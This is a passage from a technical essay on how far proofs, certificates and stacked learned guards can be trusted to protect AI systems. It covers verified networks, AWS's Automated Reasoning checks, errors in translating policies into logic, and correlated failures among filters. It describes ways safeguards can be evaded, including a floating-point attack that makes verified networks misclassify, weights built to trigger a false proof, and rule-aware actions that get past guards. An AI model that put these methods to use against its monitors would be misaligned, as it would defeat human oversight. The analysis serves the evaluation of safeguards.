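So the failed boxes alone are weak evidence that an attacker could get through. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 examples gave much better evidence. Some known toxic messages scored far below the thresholds, including a list of sexist remarks and another of insults about Chinese people. These real false accepts also make the single-box result unsurprising, since a box drawn around all the examples must fail if any one of them does.

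If a box had passed, the certificate would have been valid for every point inside it, but of limited use. On fresh examples, the single box for Llama contained only 23% of the toxic messages, so the proof would not have covered the rest. An attacker would also try to write a message unlike the known ones. The proof would also not have covered the earlier layers, which determine which point represents a message.

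Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the toxic examples and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The table compares this "certified" share with the result of an ordinary test on 100 toxic messages.

| Classifier | Threshold | Certified share | Caught in the test | Lowest score among the 10,000 |
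|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 0.003 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 0.070 |

The certified share is exact for the fitted cloud, but nobody has shown that real toxic messages follow the cloud's shape. For BERT, the two figures are 31 percentage points apart. With a stricter threshold of 0.13, BERT's certified share rises to 100%, yet one of the examples used to fit the cloud scores 0.070 and would still get through. The test figures are not bounds either, because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds using test messages of this kind. A buyer would probably learn more from the share of the 10,000 examples that each classifier passes than from any of the certificates.

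### Proofs about real numbers

Even a correct proof about a whole network usually describes a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verifiers generally assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use this difference.

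They trained small image classifiers and used a verifier called MIPVerify, which is supposed to give either a proof or a counterexample. Their attack had three steps:

1. Take an image that the verifier calls robust, and darken it until the verifier only just still calls it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the image closest to a wrong label.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per brightness value, keeping those that push the result closer to the wrong label, until rounding errors tip it over.

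The experiment used 64 images and five standard ways of computing the same network, making 320 cases. In 82 of them, it found an image that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out. All five methods failed at least once. A fast method with larger rounding errors failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

An ordinary photograph is unlikely to fall into this gap by accident, because its score is usually much further from the boundary than the rounding error. But people use proofs to protect against someone who deliberately searches for exceptions. Jia and Rinard also built a network whose weights caused a second verifier, CROWN, to produce a false proof. A company that relies on a verifier when accepting networks from outside suppliers could face that attack.

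Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and promising it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has proved that this margin is large enough and a malicious supplier can magnify the rounding errors. A verifier can instead account for the worst possible rounding, but its proof then holds only for a particular way of doing the arithmetic. On a server where the rounding changes with the load, the proof would have to cover every order of addition that the server might use. Restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced values eliminates rounding errors, but researchers know less about how to train such networks well.

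The gap still affects the competition's rules. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, but could miss the output condition by up to 0.0001 and still earn full points. Such a near miss did not count against a verifier that had proved there was no counterexample. Two verifiers could therefore give contradictory answers to the same question and both earn full points.

### The specification gap

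Better arithmetic can't fix a property that fails to describe what people want. The ACAS Xu requirement that 35 networks violated was precise but wrong. Most of the image properties in the competition cover only whether a label stays the same, as do the certificates for smoothed classifiers. Nobody can write "this reply doesn't mislead the customer" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. Some policies are undecidable, so even a perfect description of them would not give an exact guard. If a language model translates the policy into logic, the translation may also be wrong.

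A proof about a network depends on a mathematical model of the network, the stated property and the stated inputs, but the phrase "provably safe" specifies none of these.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

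Proponents of formal verification mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems in critical roles, because testers can't try every situation and the first failure might be catastrophic. A proof covers every situation in the formal model. It can also be much easier to check than to find, so people could let an untrusted AI search for it.

For the airline's refunds, the world model would describe how each command changes the customer's booking and the airline's accounts, and the specification would forbid total payments above $50 without approval. Both are easy to write because the payment system is software. Guaranteeing that customers aren't misled would require a model of how people read replies and what they do next, and nobody has such a model.

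Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the second kind of case is normal. Proofs are about symbols, and their conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, an adequate model would have to include a great deal of human biology, along with measurements that nobody can make. Dickson adds that checking a certificate for a physical machine requires both checking the mathematics and repeatedly inspecting the machine to confirm that it matches the model. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to matter.

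Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model, and that the approach can be useful in limited domains without a model of everything. Engineers already work this way when they calculate the load on a bridge from simplified physics and add a safety margin.

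That defence seems convincing for narrow uses, such as controlling a power grid, where engineers have tested models over decades. It is less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the assistant's most important effects depend on what those people do. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems in days or weeks, which makes properties easier to prove but doesn't supply the specification or show that the world model is accurate.

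The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop these ideas. Published verification results are still far from the full framework. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation, and they describe scaling these guarantees to complex real-world systems as an open problem.

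The closest examples in the 2026 competition are small control tasks, in which the verifier checks a controller together with a model of the thing it controls. In one set, the systems have two to six state variables, and the winner answered all 12 questions, half with proofs and half with counterexamples. Another set tests the stability of a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, and the winner answered all 80 questions. The world model in that set is a small trained network that approximates the drone's equations of motion. The proofs cover a drone that moves exactly as the network predicts, and engineers would need flight tests to find out how closely a real drone matches those predictions.

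## Proof checkers that depend on a learned translator

The airline's replies are in English, but a proof needs formulas, so proving anything about a reply requires translating it first. In current products, a language model does the translating. The best-documented example is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its set of safeguards for AI applications. A company uploads a policy document, and the service checks a chatbot's answers against it.

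AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and "provable assurance". A later AWS notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), repeated the 99% figure and offered "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". The accuracy figure and the guarantee both describe something real, but in different parts of the product, because a proof has no accuracy rate and a figure like 99% normally comes from a test.

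### One question through the system

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain the service with the admission policy of an imaginary park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee in credits, which are worth $1 each, cost 60 cents and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

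A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

A language model turns the policy into a list of variables and logical rules, which An and colleagues call a policy model, before any question arrives. One rule sets the low-season admission fee at 0.75 times the base fee. When the question arrives, three language models separately translate the question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a claim. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40, and the claim is that she cannot enter.

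A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then compares the three translations. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree. It calls the share that agree a "confidence score", but this is not the probability that the translations are right. A score of 1.0 means only that the three models gave equivalent translations.

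Finally, the solver tests the claim against the policy model. There are four main verdicts:

- *Valid*: the claim is true in every case that fits the rules and the premises.
- *Invalid*: the claim is false in every such case.
- *Satisfiable*: the claim is true in some cases and false in others.
- *Impossible*: no case fits both the rules and the premises.

The verdict here is "satisfiable". Without credits, the senior pays ($37.50 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. If she uses 15 credits, her discount falls to 25% and the fee rises to $38.125 before tax, but she pays only $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. So she can get in, and the chatbot was wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer when An and colleagues used them as judges. Those models are old, but they dismissed the credits without working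 out the cost, which is the kind of mistake a solver avoids.

The result still depends on the translation. An and colleagues take "final expense" to mean the money the visitor spends. If it means the admission fee, she owes tax on the full $38.125, the route with credits costs $35.94, and the chatbot was right.

| Step | Who or what does it | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the policy into variables and rules | a language model | yes |
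| Merge variables that seem to mean the same thing | a text-similarity model and a clustering rule | partly |
| Look for contradictory rules and unused variables | a fixed program | no |
| Review and correct the rules (optional) | people, with repairs suggested by a language model | partly |
| Translate the question and answer | three language models | yes |
| Compare the translations | a solver | no |
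| Test the claim against the rules | a solver | no |

If the solver has no bugs, a "valid" verdict proves that the claim follows from the rules and premises the solver received. The last box in the drawing is a fixed rule, but learned components produce the formulas it checks. The airline's refund check had the same weakness when the language model filled in the "manager approved" field.

### What the 99% measures

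An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of these, 377 answers are correct. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or negating the claim. They ran each answer three times, which gives 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the translated policies by hand. These are the results when all three translations had to agree:

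| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

The paper's headline is that the service "exceeds 99% soundness". In logic, a sound system never approves anything false, so ten wrong approvals would settle the matter. An and colleagues define soundness differently, as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

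The usual measures give quite different results. Precision is 169/179, or 94.4%, so about 1 in 18 approvals was wrong. Recall is 169/1,131, or 14.9%, so the service failed to approve about 6 in 7 correct answers. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is about 42%.

Under the definition, any checker that rarely approves answers gets a high score. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Because a third of the answers are incorrect, a checker that approved 3 in 100 at random would make a wrong approval in only about 1 decision in 100, so it would score about 99%.

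An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same answers. The first row below is calculated.

| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| LINC, an earlier system that translates into logic | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
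| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

In these rows, soundness falls steadily as the number of approvals rises. The single judge with extended thinking approved almost four times as many answers as Amazon's service, and its precision was only 1.7 percentage points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The service's low approval rate may also come partly from the extracted rules rather than the solver. When the three judges read those rules instead of the original document, their soundness rose to 98.9%, with a recall of 24.7%.

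Precision depends on how many of the answers being checked are wrong, and a decent chatbot would be wrong less than a third of the time. Suppose 5% of the airline's draft replies are wrong and the checkers behave as they did in this test. About 0.6% of the replies that Amazon's service approved would then be wrong, compared with 0.8% for the single judge. The service would approve about 14% of all replies and the judge about 53%.

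The test doesn't quite support "exceeds 99%" as a bound, either. If the 1,689 decisions were independent, ten wrong approvals would give an upper limit of almost exactly 1% on the rate of wrong approvals, at 95% confidence. But the decisions come from 563 answers run three times each, so the real limit is higher.

AWS doesn't explain in its notices how it arrived at "up to 99% accuracy". The figure may come from another test. In the paper's test, the service detected 15% of the correct responses, and the only measure near 99% was the paper's version of soundness.

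### The case for the design

An and colleagues acknowledge most of this, including that their measure "rewards abstention", and they report recall beside it. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and reasonably want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. A missed approval also does little harm if the airline can revise the reply or pass the customer to a person.

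The solver's feedback helps with revision. When the verdict is "satisfiable", the solver gives one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, such as the senior with and without credits. On policies from six businesses, a language model that used this feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer several chances to be approved. The test set includes 14 questions that the documents can't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one of them. The three judges together had approved answers to nine, and each of three other learned checkers had approved answers to all 14. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large and is probably the best evidence that the logic helps.

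The other advantage is that people can inspect the formulas. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions. The translation didn't connect the two, so it contained one rule that refused a refund to everyone who didn't travel and another that granted one to passengers denied boarding. When a chatbot told such a passenger that she could have a refund, Amazon's service, which checks for contradictions first, returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that tested only whether the claim followed from the rules would have approved both "yes" and "no".

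Correcting that policy took several person-hours. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the cases had incorrect answers, so zero wrong approvals is compatible with a false-accept rate of up to 15%. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the test cases while making their corrections. They found questions that only the airline could answer. For example, the policy offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who waited and flew can claim it.

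Reviewing a long policy takes much longer. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. At two minutes each, one person would need about 49 hours to read them, not counting the time to check how the rules interact.

### What a "valid" verdict leaves out

The product documentation is worded more carefully than the announcements. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may find the claim valid.

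A proof checker can also accept a conclusion that rests on a lie. Suppose a customer who has taken her outbound flight writes that she never boarded. The translators may turn her claim into a premise, and "you can have a full refund" may then follow from the airline's rules. The proof would be valid, so catching the false premise would require a check against the booking record.

AWS also states in the documentation that the service does not protect against prompt injection. The service validates whatever text it receives, and AWS tells customers to combine it with content filters, which are usually learned models. The service does not check text unrelated to the policy's variables.

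Finally, the service returns findings but does not block anything, so the airline has to write code that acts on them. The published 99.4% applies only if that code releases just the replies judged "valid", because An and colleagues counted every other verdict as a rejection. Recall was 15%, so an airline would be tempted to block only the "invalid" replies and release the ambiguous and satisfiable ones, but the 99.4% would not apply to that guard.

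### Silent errors in translation

Some translation errors are easier to notice than others. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that Claude, the best of five models, made errors in about 25.5% of the solver programs it wrote. Most of these errors were mismatched data types, which usually stop the program from running. The study also found that models added assumptions that were not in the legal text, and a program with an extra assumption can still run.

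*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts mistranslations into types. Applied to the airline's policy, three of them might look like this:

| Error | What the policy means | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | If we cancel the flight, the customer gets a refund. | If the customer gets a refund, we cancelled the flight. |
| Wrong connective | If we cancel the flight, the customer gets a refund. | We cancel the flight and the customer gets a refund. |
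| Wrong quantifier | A refund requires every flight on the ticket to be unused. | A refund requires some flight on the ticket to be unused. |

The last of these errors could go unnoticed through a lot of testing. Under either version, an untouched ticket gets a refund and a fully used one doesn't, so the airline would notice the error only if it tested a half-used ticket.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study errors of this kind, in which the wrong formula runs and gets the same verdict as the right one. Four of them also worked on Amazon's paper. They point out that a method that sees only the verdict must give both formulas the same score, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

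Researchers trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to read a problem and its translation and estimate whether the translation is correct. On 950 translations, 260 of which were wrong without causing an error, the model scored a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one 96.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and sampling five translations and measuring how well they agreed gave 86.3%.

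*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method in which models translate a text into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, a learned judge looks for the step that went wrong. But if the first step turns "every flight" into "some flight", an accurate translation back will also contain "some flight", and the third step will reproduce the wrong formula. The two formulas will then match, so the solver will not detect the error. This may be why the method scored only 57.8% in a separate comparison by Singh and colleagues, whose own approach scored 95.0%.

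Their detector is itself a learned component, trained to predict whether a translation matches one reference formula. When a panel of language models voted on what some disputed texts meant, the detector matched the panel less well than an ordinary language-model judge did (67.9% against 77.8%). It scored only 64.2% on one set of problems in an unfamiliar logical style.

Fixed checks can catch some errors with few false alarms. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a numerical check on formal mathematics flagged 85 statements in one collection, all of which were already labelled incorrect. A check on meaning found more defects but was less reliable. Of its 367 flags in another collection, 184 were translation defects and 143 were false alarms. Some errors were in the original mathematics, and the models had translated them faithfully. A faithful translation of an airline's written policy would likewise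 preserve any mistake in it.

### Translators that agree and are wrong

Amazon's service relies on agreement between translators. Going from one translation to three cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also roughly halved recall. If the three translators' mistakes had been independent, we would expect fewer than one wrong approval to remain. One likely reason for the other nine or so is that all three translate into the same policy model, so an error in its rules affects every translation.

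Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, tested whether agreement between two translators is good evidence that a translation is correct. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, working separately, translated the requirements for four hardware designs into logic. They disagreed on 45 requirements, and every disagreement exposed a real error. They agreed on 11, and two of those translations were wrong. Agreement was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct translation than disagreement was a reliable sign of an error. With so few cases, the true share of wrong agreements could be from about 2% to 52%.

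In one example, the instructions for a gift card program set a limit of $500, add a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and require an error for "a load that would take it over" the limit. Read literally, they allow a load of $495.01, even though the bonus then takes the total over the limit. Two separate translators and three models that wrote the program all counted the bonus toward the limit and rejected the load. Many shop owners would probably want that, but nobody had asked the owner in this case. Shashank's checker certified all three programs, although each violated the literal rule.

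Shashank then added another translator, told to adopt whichever reading of an ambiguous phrase the others had not chosen. Across ten programming tasks, this removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 true ones. A refined version of the rule withheld only three true certificates. The approach depends on a model first flagging the ambiguous phrases, which it did in all three tasks where the translators agreed on a wrong reading.

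Majority voting can also select a translation that is too lenient. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had a model translate an AWS rule that all methods in an interface must have logging enabled. Four of its ten translations meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", which an interface with no methods satisfies. Three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". AWS treats an interface with no logging as a violation, so the most common translation was wrong.

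The method looks for a formula that is at least as strict as the intended rule. A solver orders the candidates from strictest to most lenient. Starting from the strictest, a language model checks at each step only whether the extra cases that the next formula allows would still satisfy the rule. If the strictest candidates are at least as strict as the rule and the model never wrongly accepts extra cases, the chosen formula is safe to enforce, though it may block some things that the rule allows.

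Acar and Goldweber tried this on 64 AWS rules and found that the candidate translations differed on 20. An expert judged the choices on those 20:

| Method | Matches the expert's version | Safe but too strict | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Stepwise search | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Finding no unsafe choices in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. A larger study of 152 rules found three unsafe choices but may have missed others, because only those flagged by a learned judge were inspected. The proof is correct, but its main assumption is about a learned component that sometimes violates that assumption. The method also can't help when every candidate contains the same mistake.

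### Rules that a model drafts and code enforces

Translation errors are easier to manage if the translator runs only once, before the product goes live. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model turn a written policy into rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. A fixed program checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a learned judge compares them with the original text. From then on, a fixed program enforces them on every tool call, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get a rule waived.

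Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical records assistant, using the policy that Hong and colleagues had written for it. Even in runs where the checks by Hong's team were active, the new rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage, because Hong's team had hand-coded only 23 of the policy's 88 rules.

That may be right, but the block rate can't establish it. In 86 of those ordinary runs, the agent tried to change the records, and the rules blocked 85 of them. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. Some of the blocks may have been correct under the policy, and because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't go back and ask for confirmation. But a bad translation that blocked every change would have produced nearly the same result,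 86 out of 86. To tell whether the translation was bad, someone would have to compare the rules with the policy and count the false rejects.

AWS announced a commercial product of this type, Greenlight, in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) describes how it works in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and from logs of past tool calls. A solver flags conflicts between the rules, and before approving a rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A program outside the agent then checks every tool call and blocks any that break an approved rule.

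This is a stronger design than checking replies, because a tool call already has a fixed format and nobody has to translate it while the customer waits. A solver can prove that no permitted call breaks the rule as written, but it can't prove that the rule matches what the staff meant. That guarantee is narrower than the claim by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", quoted in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). If the model drafts "some flight on the ticket is unused" and the staff approve it, Greenlight will enforce that rule every time, and customers with half-flown tickets will get refunds. The preview of past calls would reveal the mistake only if the log included a half-flown ticket and somebody noticed that the rule let it through.

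## Adding up the parts: several learned safeguards in one system

Most products combine several safeguards. The airline's assistant already has a filter, a judge and a $50 limit, and its vendor could add more filters or a proof checker. Tests can measure each part's error rate, but the airline needs one error rate for the whole system. How to combine the rates depends on how the parts are connected and whether they fail on the same inputs.

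### Three filters that each miss 1%

Suppose three learned filters check every message, and a message gets through only if all three pass it. Each filter misses 1% of unacceptable messages. A vendor might multiply the three rates and advertise that only one unacceptable message in a million gets through.

Multiplying the miss rates is right only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. If all three filters miss exactly the same messages, the joint miss rate is 1%, and the second and third filters add nothing. If no message gets past all three, the joint rate is zero. Each filter's miss rate is 1% in both cases, so the vendor can't work out the joint rate from the individual rates.

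The joint miss rate usually lies somewhere in between, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose 1% of unacceptable messages are hard, and each filter misses half of these, independently of the others. All three then miss a hard message one time in eight, which gives a joint rate of 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. The filters' other misses are spread thinly over the easy messages and add almost nothing. The joint rate is 1,250 times the advertised one in a million. A fourth filter of the same kind would only halve it, to 1 in 1,600, whereas multiplying the filters' individual miss rates would give a hundredfold improvement.

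In general, if k filters miss shares m₁, …, mₖ of the unacceptable messages, then

max(0, m₁ + … + mₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ share that all of them miss ≤ min(m₁, …, mₖ).

The upper bound holds because a message that the best filter catches can't get past all of them. The lower bound is above zero only for very poor filters. For example, if two filters each miss 60% of messages, at least 20% of messages must get past both.

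False rejects add up instead, because one filter is enough to block a message. If the filters wrongly block shares f₁, …, fₖ of the acceptable messages, then

max(f₁, …, fₖ) ≤ share that at least one blocks ≤ f₁ + … + fₖ.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several guards on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless inputs. WildGuard and Granite Guardian each missed 10.9% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. A system that blocks whatever either guard flags would miss 1.2% of the harmful inputs if the guards' misses were independent, but the published rates are consistent with anything from 0% to 10.9%. It would wrongly block between about 8% and 16% of the harmless inputs. Adding Llama Guard 3, which missed 3.9%, would guarantee that the combined system misses at most 3.9% of these harmful inputs. But Llama Guard 3 also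 flagged 43% of the harmless inputs, so the combined system would block at least that many.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The case for it depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

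Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

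The students had not copied from each other. Programs from different universities failed together, as did programs from the same university, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They tested only one problem, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

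*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages helped little. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

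A majority vote among three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Dropping that program without any voting would have cut the average to about 173.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much the same text, so they might share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

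More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The airline would therefore be unwise to use the same model to write replies and to judge them.

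*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, all now old, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) showed how shared errors affect voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on about 1 question in 62 (1.6%). If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time. As with the three translators in Amazon's service, agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

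### What makes errors less alike

These studies mostly concern answers, whereas a guard only passes or blocks a message. Two guards that both miss a message have made the same mistake, so the important measure is how often they miss the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 agent actions that a guard should block, such as deleting a production database. The guards were four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text.

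| Pair of guards | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second judge halved the misses, and adding the fixed rules cut them by almost 90%, even though the rules alone missed more than the second judge did.

Using judges from different vendors made little difference. Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent guards that would produce it, so two independent guards count as 2. With referrals to a human counted as misses, pairs of judges from one vendor scored 1.22 to 1.32. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four, on a smaller set of actions, gave 1.26 to 1.34. Pairing the fixed rules with any one judge gave 1.86 to 2.09. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same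 company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and other features.

The same pattern appeared in larger combinations. Any three of the four judges together missed between 19 and 32 of the 560 actions, again counting referrals as misses. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of those, and the fixed rules caught between 17 and 28. Lowering a guard's own miss rate doesn't necessarily help the combination. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

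This is good evidence for combining different kinds of guard, but Yang avoids claiming that rules and judges are independent. Only 7 actions in the table got past both the rules and the judge, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On another team's set of risky code snippets, where every guard missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Also, no one attacked the guards. An attacker who has read the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

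A guard that uses different information should also help, though these studies didn't test that. The airline's filter and judge both read the customer's words, so a plausible lie may get past both. A fixed check against the booking record doesn't rely on what the customer says.

### A thousand steps in a row

Filters back each other up, so the system fails only if all of them fail. In a long task, by contrast, a single failed step can spoil the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes 1,000 steps without a failure with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

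| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Clustered failures make filters less effective, but they make long tasks more likely to finish without a failure. Suppose each task has 1,000 steps, and one task in ten is hard, with a 1% failure rate per step, while the other nine never fail. The average success rate is still 99.9% per step, but 90% of tasks finish without a failure, compared with 37% if every step had the same independent chance of failing. The failures are concentrated in a few tasks, which would probably have failed anyway.

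Other kinds of dependence do hurt. An agent may get worse as its record of earlier steps grows, and a vendor that tests only short tasks won't notice. If the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.3% at the thousandth, only about 13.5% of thousand-step tasks finish without a failure. One mistake can also cause more, as when an agent writes down the wrong fare and then relies on its own note. This doesn't change the share of tasks with no failures, but it makes the failed tasks worse.

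The exact formula needs no independence. If qᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds when all the earlier steps have succeeded, then

P(no failures in n steps) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Checking each step helps a lot if the checks catch most failures. If a judge catches nine failed steps in ten and the agent then redoes them correctly, the rate of uncorrected failures per step drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, and 90% of the 1,000-step tasks finish without one. If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the agent and catches only half of the failed steps, about 61% do.

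### Promises that depend on other promises

The airline's judge compares each draft with the retrieved passages. Its vendor might promise that at most 1 reply in 500 contradicts the policy, as long as retrieval has found the right passages. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Each part guarantees something about its output if its input meets a condition, and another part has to guarantee that condition.

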